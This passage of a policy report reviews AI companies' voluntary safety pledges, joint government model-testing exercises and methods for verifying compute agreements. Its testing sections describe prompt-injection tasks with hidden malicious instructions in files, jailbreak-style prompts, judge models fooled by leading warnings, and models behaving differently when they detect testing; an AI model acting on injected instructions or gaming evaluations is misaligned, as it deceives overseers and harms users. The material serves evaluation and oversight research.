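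Some high scores are also misleading. Half of the companies got full marks for labelling by default because they made no audio or image models. Inflection, a chatbot maker, met 11 of the 30 indicators, or 37 percent. Without the four labelling points, it would have 7 of 26, or 27 percent. Meta earned the child protection point for its partnerships with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose to reward constructive steps without subtracting points for contradictory ones.

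The two graders initially agreed on 76 percent of the scores, which the paper calls substantial. That seems generous for yes-or-no questions, where two people guessing would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments. Nobody had specified what a company must do to "advance privacy", for example, so the graders had to decide for themselves.

The July 2023 version also had an odd scope, covering only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model released by then. Under a strict reading, a signatory that never built such a model had promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model. To get around these limits, the researchers graded each company on its flagship model.

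The study is good evidence of what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence of whether they had changed their practices. It has no matching scores for 2022, and its search for evidence began in January 2023, six months before the first company signed, so companies may have earned some points for things they were already doing.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The second major set of pledges was more demanding. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

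In the framework, the company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the extreme case, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds.

That promise is firmer than anything developers accepted in the Paris Call for AI safety and security of November 2026. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds. Companies may also change their approach, but they must then publish an update with their reasons. They promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share withheld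 details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

### Who published a framework

Ten signatories published a final framework by the deadline, or eleven if Nvidia's was on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Magic and Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in early February 2025, most of them within days of the deadline.

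Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft in February. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and finished the framework in August. Six signatories had still published nothing when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

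Of the 20 companies, 12 eventually published what they had promised. The deadline was the easiest part of the pledge to check, and the campaign group The Midas Project ran a public tracker of the results. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group also found strengths in the published policies, such as attention to biological weapons and to models that deceive their developers.

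A company that hasn't published a framework may still have one. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give a framework to the AI Office, so it might have one that only officials have seen, although it promised in Seoul to publish one.

### What the frameworks contain

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has scored the twelve frameworks in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 percent, and firm promises earn more than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers deliberately read only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish so many more documents of other kinds.

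The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. A company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and many go well beyond what the companies signed. For example, most companies scored zero on the criterion of having an executive risk officer, which the Seoul text doesn't call for. The 18 percent figure therefore doesn't show what share of their Seoul promises the companies kept.

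Two of the findings bear directly on the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Thresholds worded this way are hard for others to assess. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised to give reasons for changes.

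The study covers only documents, so a company could score well and then ignore what it wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Its draft framework, which was not binding even on the company's own terms, had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month after the model, no longer included them.

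### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case was less clear. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called the release experimental. It published a model card 22 days later. Critics said the card was late and gave too little detail about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

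The critics relied on two promises, which were to be transparent about how the company carries out the commitments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing its models. Neither promise has a deadline, and the companies did not promise a report for each model. Google could therefore argue that publishing a model card three weeks after an experimental release was transparent enough. The critics could answer that people were already using the model, even if Google called it experimental, and that information about its risks would have been most useful before they started.

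The 2023 White House commitments supported the critics more strongly, because in them Google had promised to publish reports for all significant new public releases. But these commitments also set no deadline. Both sides had a case, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. One more sentence in the Seoul text would have settled most of the argument, for example by requiring companies to publish test results on the day the public gets access.

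A similar dispute had arisen over government testers' access to models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 countries published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, named after the Hiroshima summit where the work began. Its 11 recommended actions cover matters such as testing, security and incident reporting. Companies did not sign it as they did the White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting framework for companies to describe how they apply the code.

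The framework is a seven-part questionnaire in which companies describe, for example, how they identify risks, whether outsiders test their systems, and how they handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Twenty organisations filed in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Meta and xAI did not file.

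Because all participants answer the same questions, readers can compare two companies' answers and see, for instance, that both use outside testers or that only one has a process for reporting incidents. They usually can't tell which company's tests are harder or how each company's models performed, because the framework has no common tests or pass marks. One company might describe a month of expert red-teaming in nearly the same words that another uses for an afternoon of it. The OECD published a comparison of the answers in September 2025, but it also relied on what organisations had written about themselves.

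A questionnaire is still more useful than a declaration with no reporting, because readers can see when a company leaves an answer blank or evades the question. It would be more useful if it asked for facts that readers could compare directly, such as the number of days outside testers had with a model before release.

### The scorecards in 2026

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas and supplemented public sources with a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for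 an F.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? | SaferAI's score for the framework (2025) | Overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | – | D- (0.88) |
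| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | – | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | F (0.33) |

Companies that signed the commitments in Seoul did not reliably get better grades. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, but their grades are almost the same, and Mistral signed but came last. Publishing a framework is a somewhat better predictor of a high grade. The top four companies have all published one, but so has xAI, which ranked below them.

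Anthropic reported in the survey that it had implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its framework. The index records the same for Meta, and work in progress for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. This is closer to evidence about practice than anything in the earlier studies, but it comes largely from the companies, and the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with other developers. Their industry association announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but didn't say which firms had shared what.

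In the survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, though it may still notify governments. The Seoul text is vague enough to permit this, since it only says that companies should share details with governments "as appropriate".

Most seriously, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some have made pausing depend on what competitors do, but the Seoul text has no exception for this. A company that continued past its own threshold because a rival had done so would struggle to explain how it was keeping its promise not to develop or deploy such a model. Signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, but that clause covers the methods for meeting the commitments, and it is a stretch to read it as permission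 to drop the most important commitment.

The change also fits the theory of unenforced promises. Companies made the pledge when their models were far from the thresholds and they could keep it without giving anything up. Keeping it has become burdensome as the models have improved.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. The complaint is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

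The index also measures much more than whether companies kept their promises. Companies can lose marks for not answering the institute's survey, or for not endorsing an open letter the institute organised calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, although no company had promised a government to do either. The grade is best read as a panel's opinion of a company's overall conduct, and the entries on individual pledges are more useful for judging whether it kept its promises.

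Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute had also added two indicators and one expert.

### Did the pledges change what companies did?

The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best evidence that the pledge affected what companies did. Five companies published their frameworks in early February 2025, just before a deadline they had accepted nine months earlier. The pledge very probably determined at least when they published, since other explanations for so many publishing within the same few days are hard to find. It may also be why some of them wrote a framework at all.

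The case is much weaker for the leading developers. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs by the summit, so the Seoul text partly turned their existing practice into a general promise. It may have made the policies harder to withdraw later, but the companies' retreat on pauses suggests that it did not protect the contents very well.

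A framework published or updated now is weak evidence that a voluntary pledge works, because legislation gives companies another reason to have one. By early 2025 the EU had adopted the AI Act and experts were drafting its code of practice, so companies with European customers could expect to need a framework anyway. California has required one from large developers since January 2026. The pledge may still have mattered indirectly, by giving legislators a model to copy.

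Evidence of changed practice is scarcer. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements with its AI institute signed after the White House commitments. This practice was new, and the government had a record of it. But both sides had their own reasons to sign, so it is hard to credit the commitments with more than encouragement. Most other indicators have no clear baseline for measuring change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a persistent gap between companies' published policies and their practices, including on basic matters such as independent oversight.

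Better evidence would not be very hard to gather. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report, six months after signing, what it has done to meet each commitment and what it changed because of the commitments. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate. A report of existing practices on the day of signing would make this harder, because a company could hardly claim later to have introduced a test that it had already listed.

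### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The pledges in the new White House Accord on Super Intelligence offer a chance to collect that evidence. President Trump signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

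1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems are fixed.

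Banks have long used a similar arrangement. Someone else checks the work of the engineers who run a control, because those engineers may not notice that it has failed or may not want to say so. The accord also fills a gap that SaferAI had found in its study, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord is not legally binding, creates no new regulatory requirements, and has no penalty for companies that ignore it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

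The companies may still have reasons to worry about displeasing the administration. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security (Future of Life Institute). The department used export-control powers unrelated to the accord, but a company might expect officials to use such powers more readily against one that had embarrassed the president. The government task force that follows up the accord has encouraged this impression. When it began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This kind of pressure can work, but it depends on the mood of officials, and companies can't know in advance what will provoke them.

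The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

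These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because journalists can ask six companies on 1 January who their auditor is. But they do not ensure that the audits will be useful. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies write the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors start work up to a month before those standards are due. Under the four layers, the auditors' findings go to the board, but the companies have not promised to publish them. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly firm, writing undemanding standards and holding one meeting.

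Parts of the accord require little new from some signatories. Anthropic's safety framework already included commitments to outside audits, and several other signatories have had internal safety teams for years. If these companies announce a team and an auditor in December, that will be weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

xAI is a better test. In the summer, the experts who graded it for the *AI Safety Index* saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If SpaceX can show by January that it has hired people for one, given them authority over the release of its models, and let an outsider check their work, its practice will have changed within months of signing. The accord would then be the most likely cause, although new state laws on safety frameworks take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January, and the company's lawyers may have been asking for such a team anyway.

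## What joint government testing has shown

Audits of company pledges rely mostly on what the companies write about themselves, but government institutes can run the models. Ten of these institutes cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the only network the Paris Call names. They come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

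The institutes launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its mission statement (2024) describes them as "technical organisations". They adopted the current name in December 2025 after talks in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus on long-term priorities, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety". The new name is arguably more accurate, since the joint tests have focused more on how to test models than on which models are safe.

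The network can't order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. One member, the EU's AI Office, can demand access to models, but that power comes from the AI Act.

Members have published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise as of October 2026.

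### One model, three sets of scores

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used well-known public tests, including two that were probably too easy for it, because they wanted to learn how to test together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores side by side:

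| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% at first) | 77.5% | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first maths score for the model was more than six points below the American institute's, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they allowed its output to be. Either difference can lower a model's score even if it makes no mistakes in its maths.

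The gap of more than nine points on the reading test arose because the American team had spent extra time finding instructions that brought out the model's best performance, a practice evaluators call *elicitation*. This works better for finding out the most a model can do, for example in the hands of a determined criminal, while basic instructions may give a better idea of what ordinary users will see. A testing standard therefore has to specify how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation.

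The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the examples of step-by-step reasoning were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The institutes next examined whether a model's safeguards work outside English. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models with published weights, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language scored the answers.

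*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against trick prompts was the weakest. The report names both models but doesn't match them to their scores, so a customer can't use it to choose the safer one.

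The judge model's verdicts differed from people's on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu, at 15 percent. The disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge model accepted it because of the warning.

Human scoring was also complicated. The Canadian team, which scored the Cantonese answers, noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid copyright test in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Institutes that share copyright prompts also have to agree on which country's law applies.

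The United Kingdom led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking skills, with 130,800 runs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for it, but reports that the institutes applied a lesson from the pilot. They agreed on prompts in advance and used a single tool, Britain's open-source Inspect framework, which made the results quicker to review.

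### From chatbots to agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents. The nine members other than the United States took part. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models each used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request that led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. In a third type, the agent had to identify a risk by itself, such as a password in one of the tweets it was about to post.

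*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. The low rates reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution.

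The two judge models did worse than the judge in the language exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while a judge model might pass it because the agent hadn't finished. The human-scored results are not fully consistent either. The report gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57 percent in its Canadian section and 60 percent in its French section.

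For the cybersecurity part, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two other models hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of runs, the better model solved about two thirds of the easier collection and a tenth of the harder one. Rewording the prompts had no significant effect, and neither did removing a single tool, because the agents found alternatives. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens of text instead of 2.5 million hardly helped.

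More randomness in the output lowered one model's success rate, but the report is inconsistent about which one. The detailed analysis names Model E, while the list of key findings names Model F. An evaluator who wanted to copy the recommended settings would have to check the data.

Prompts made a large difference to reading scores in the pilot but little difference here, so evaluators can't assume they know which settings matter. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks before the full test. A standard could require this, along with a record of every setting.

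The exercises are weaker evidence on whether institutes can reproduce each other's results. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. It is unclear from the published reports whether they chose this role. Having one institute run nearly everything makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't test whether a second institute following the same instructions would get the same results. The pilot, the simplest of the exercises, is still the clearest test of that.

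### How many runs a standard should require

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so luck affects every test score. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10 percent and two institutes each run 100 independent trials. The standard error of each result is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between the two results is

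√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points.

About 95 percent of the time, the two institutes' reported failure rates will differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 8 points. One institute could report 6 percent and the other 14, even though they tested the same model in the same way and neither made a mistake. With 1,000 trials each, this margin shrinks to about 2.6 points.

Rare failures need more trials. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, an institute needs

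n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 runs. If it stopped at 100, it would miss the problem entirely 37 percent of the time. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand trials, it would need 2,995. A report that "no failures occurred" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

The main results of the fraud and leakage tests come from a single run of 156 tasks per model and language. Treating the tasks as independent trials gives a pass rate of 46 percent a margin of error of about 8 points. The overall pass rate was only 3 points lower in Hindi than in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

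A standard also has to define success when an agent gets several attempts. In the easier set of hacking puzzles, one model solved 45 of the 79 on some attempts but not on others. An agent with a 20 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each try has an average score of 20 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to an attack that a criminal can keep retrying.

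Running more trials does not correct a judge's systematic errors. Suppose the true failure rate is again 10 percent. With a judge that catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe answers, the measured rate would be 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 percent. With one that catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, it would be 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 percent. Institutes therefore need to use the same judge or check their judges against human ratings.

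### How governments get a model to test

Institutes could download every model named in the first two exercises. They can test a closed model after its release by using it as a customer would, with the developer's safeguards in place. To test it before release, or without those safeguards, they need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of NIST, relies on agreements with AI companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing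 under updated memoranda.

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some work can happen in classified settings.

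This is better access than any published joint exercise describes. But NIST's announcement doesn't mention any duty to submit every model, publish results or hold back a model that performs badly. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) lists the agreements under "testing requirement", another of its broad subject headings.

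The White House then tried to make pre-release access more systematic. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework within 60 days that would define which models were eligible for review. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies would submit those models "up to 30 days" before release. Taken literally, this sets no minimum, so a company could submit a model one day before release, which might not leave enough time for a serious test. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

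On 4 August, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft that the White House had no plans to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release the framework. In a letter whose lead signatories include ARI (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security. But they argue that secrecy prevents the public from holding the government to account, favours the largest companies and leaves Congress without a text to work from. Other governments also can't adopt a framework they haven't seen or compare their own tests with it.

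Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. OpenAI and Google both gave the government early access to new models in July, a month after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. They may have been glad to give access, but the action against Anthropic may also have influenced them.

Reported delays in the access promised at Bletchley suggest that Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has also depended on developers' goodwill. It tested an Anthropic model jointly with its American counterpart in 2024. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, saw the joint test as an early sign of real collaboration, but noted that the British government seemed to be leaning against requiring developers to give such access.

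### What a good score leaves out

A model can pass a safety test because it lacks the skill to do what an attacker asks. In the tests on leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful. If so, it will become more dangerous as its Farsi improves, even if its safeguards stay the same.

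A faulty test can also make a model look less capable than it is. The instructions for one hacking puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In other cases, an agent couldn't download a file it needed because the test machine couldn't reach the website. Signs of such faults appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed runs and 40 percent of the other's. Some of those runs might have failed anyway, but testers need to read the logs before treating a low score as evidence that a model can't hack.

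Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A result applies only to the version the institute tested, with the prompts and tools it used. Confirming that the developer releases that same version requires a separate check.

### What a non-binding text can deliver

Choosing shared test methods is close to the coordination game described earlier, in which nobody gains by using a format that others can't compare. Consistent with that prediction, the network's members have worked together since 2024 without a treaty, and in July 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's abilities, and keep logs. It is voluntary, but evaluators who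 want other institutes to trust their results have a good reason to follow it.

Governments could go further without a treaty by agreeing on a minimum number of test runs, a margin of error in every report, and a rule for checking judge models against human judgments. They could also agree on what to publish. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons. The same approach would suit the repository promised in the Paris Call.

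A non-binding agreement can't force a developer to give an institute access to a model. Governments can use such an agreement to promise that they will pass a law requiring access, or buy only from companies that allow it, but any obligation on developers would come from the law or the contract. Until governments act, developers decide which unreleased models most institutes can test. A developer that expects an embarrassing result has the most to gain from refusing, so the models that governments test before release may be safer, on average, than the ones they don't test.

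## What outsiders can verify

Government institutes can test the models that developers give them. An agreement between states that distrust each other also needs a way to find undeclared models and data centres.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses two terms from arms control for these tasks. *Correctness* means that the declared chips are doing what their owner says. *Completeness* means that the owner has declared every chip that could train a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work further, into four questions:

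1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Does that work comply with the rule?
3. Are the declared data centres also doing undeclared work?
4. Are there undeclared data centres?

A cheat needs to escape only one of these checks, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part.

Most of the basic ideas date from 2023 and 2024. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes activity logs on chips and inspections of data centres and chip factories. More recently, researchers have studied how well such methods would work against a government trying to defeat them.

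| Method | What it can detect | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors claims to check | Locations and chip numbers, or models, data and code | Proposed for AI, familiar in arms control |
| Satellite images | Large sites and construction work | Few | Satellites already in orbit |
| Grid accounting | Large unexplained use of electricity | Data on the grid and its customers | Studied on paper |
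| Power sensors on chips | Large gaps between declared and actual work | Hints about the work | Laboratory measurements |
| Records from chips | Undeclared or falsely described work | Potentially everything the chip handles | Basic features on sale, probably hackable |
| Network taps and re-runs | Falsely described work | Models, data and code | Pilot under construction |
| Secure test facility | Whether a declared model passes a test | Little, if the security holds | Tried in a pilot |
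| Inspections | Hidden chips, tampering, chips that should be off | Layout, equipment and security | Proposed for AI, routine in arms control |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | National schemes exist |

### Declarations

In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, organisations with thousands of high-end chips would declare which chips they own and what they use them for. The declaration of use is much more sensitive because it would include the models' weights, the training code and the data. Organisations would therefore submit it through technology that lets a checker run agreed tests without reading the contents.

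Data centre locations are less secret, although a rival could use them to choose military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Declarations also make cheating easier to prove. If inspectors find a large data centre that wasn't declared, they have found a breach, even if they can't tell what its chips were doing.

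### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment and power lines. Smaller sites are harder to identify. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a 10-megawatt site blends in with other industry, and some sensing methods can confirm a suspected site but can't search a whole country for one.

Analysts can also search electricity records for a large unexplained gap between the power that enters the grid and the power that known customers use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* leaves out power produced off the grid, so a data centre with its own gas turbines could escape this check. Analysts also need unfalsified grid data, probably from the government under suspicion.

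A determined government might hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether satellites could detect the waste heat. Researchers have used satellite images to track warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 megawatts. But the plant releases its water at one point on the surface, while heat from deep, scattered data-centre pods would spread out before reaching the surface. Thermal images from the Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of only 100 metres, and clouds often block the view. Analysts would have a better chance of spotting the ships and equipment that install the pods. A government would probably find it easier to hide chips in an ordinary-looking industrial building on land.

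### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could attach power sensors to check what the chips are doing, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from Nvidia's H200 chips to do this. The related data include training episodes hidden in work that the operator had declared as *serving*, or answering users' requests.

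Power readings alone are a weak check against a deliberate cheat. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that a power record can't rule out, as a share of the declared machines' capacity. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst-case figure was 1.16, more than the entire declared capacity, so it set no useful limit. A cheat who matched the energy use of the declared work could hide at least 0.41. The figure fell to 0.059 under the most restrictive conditions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

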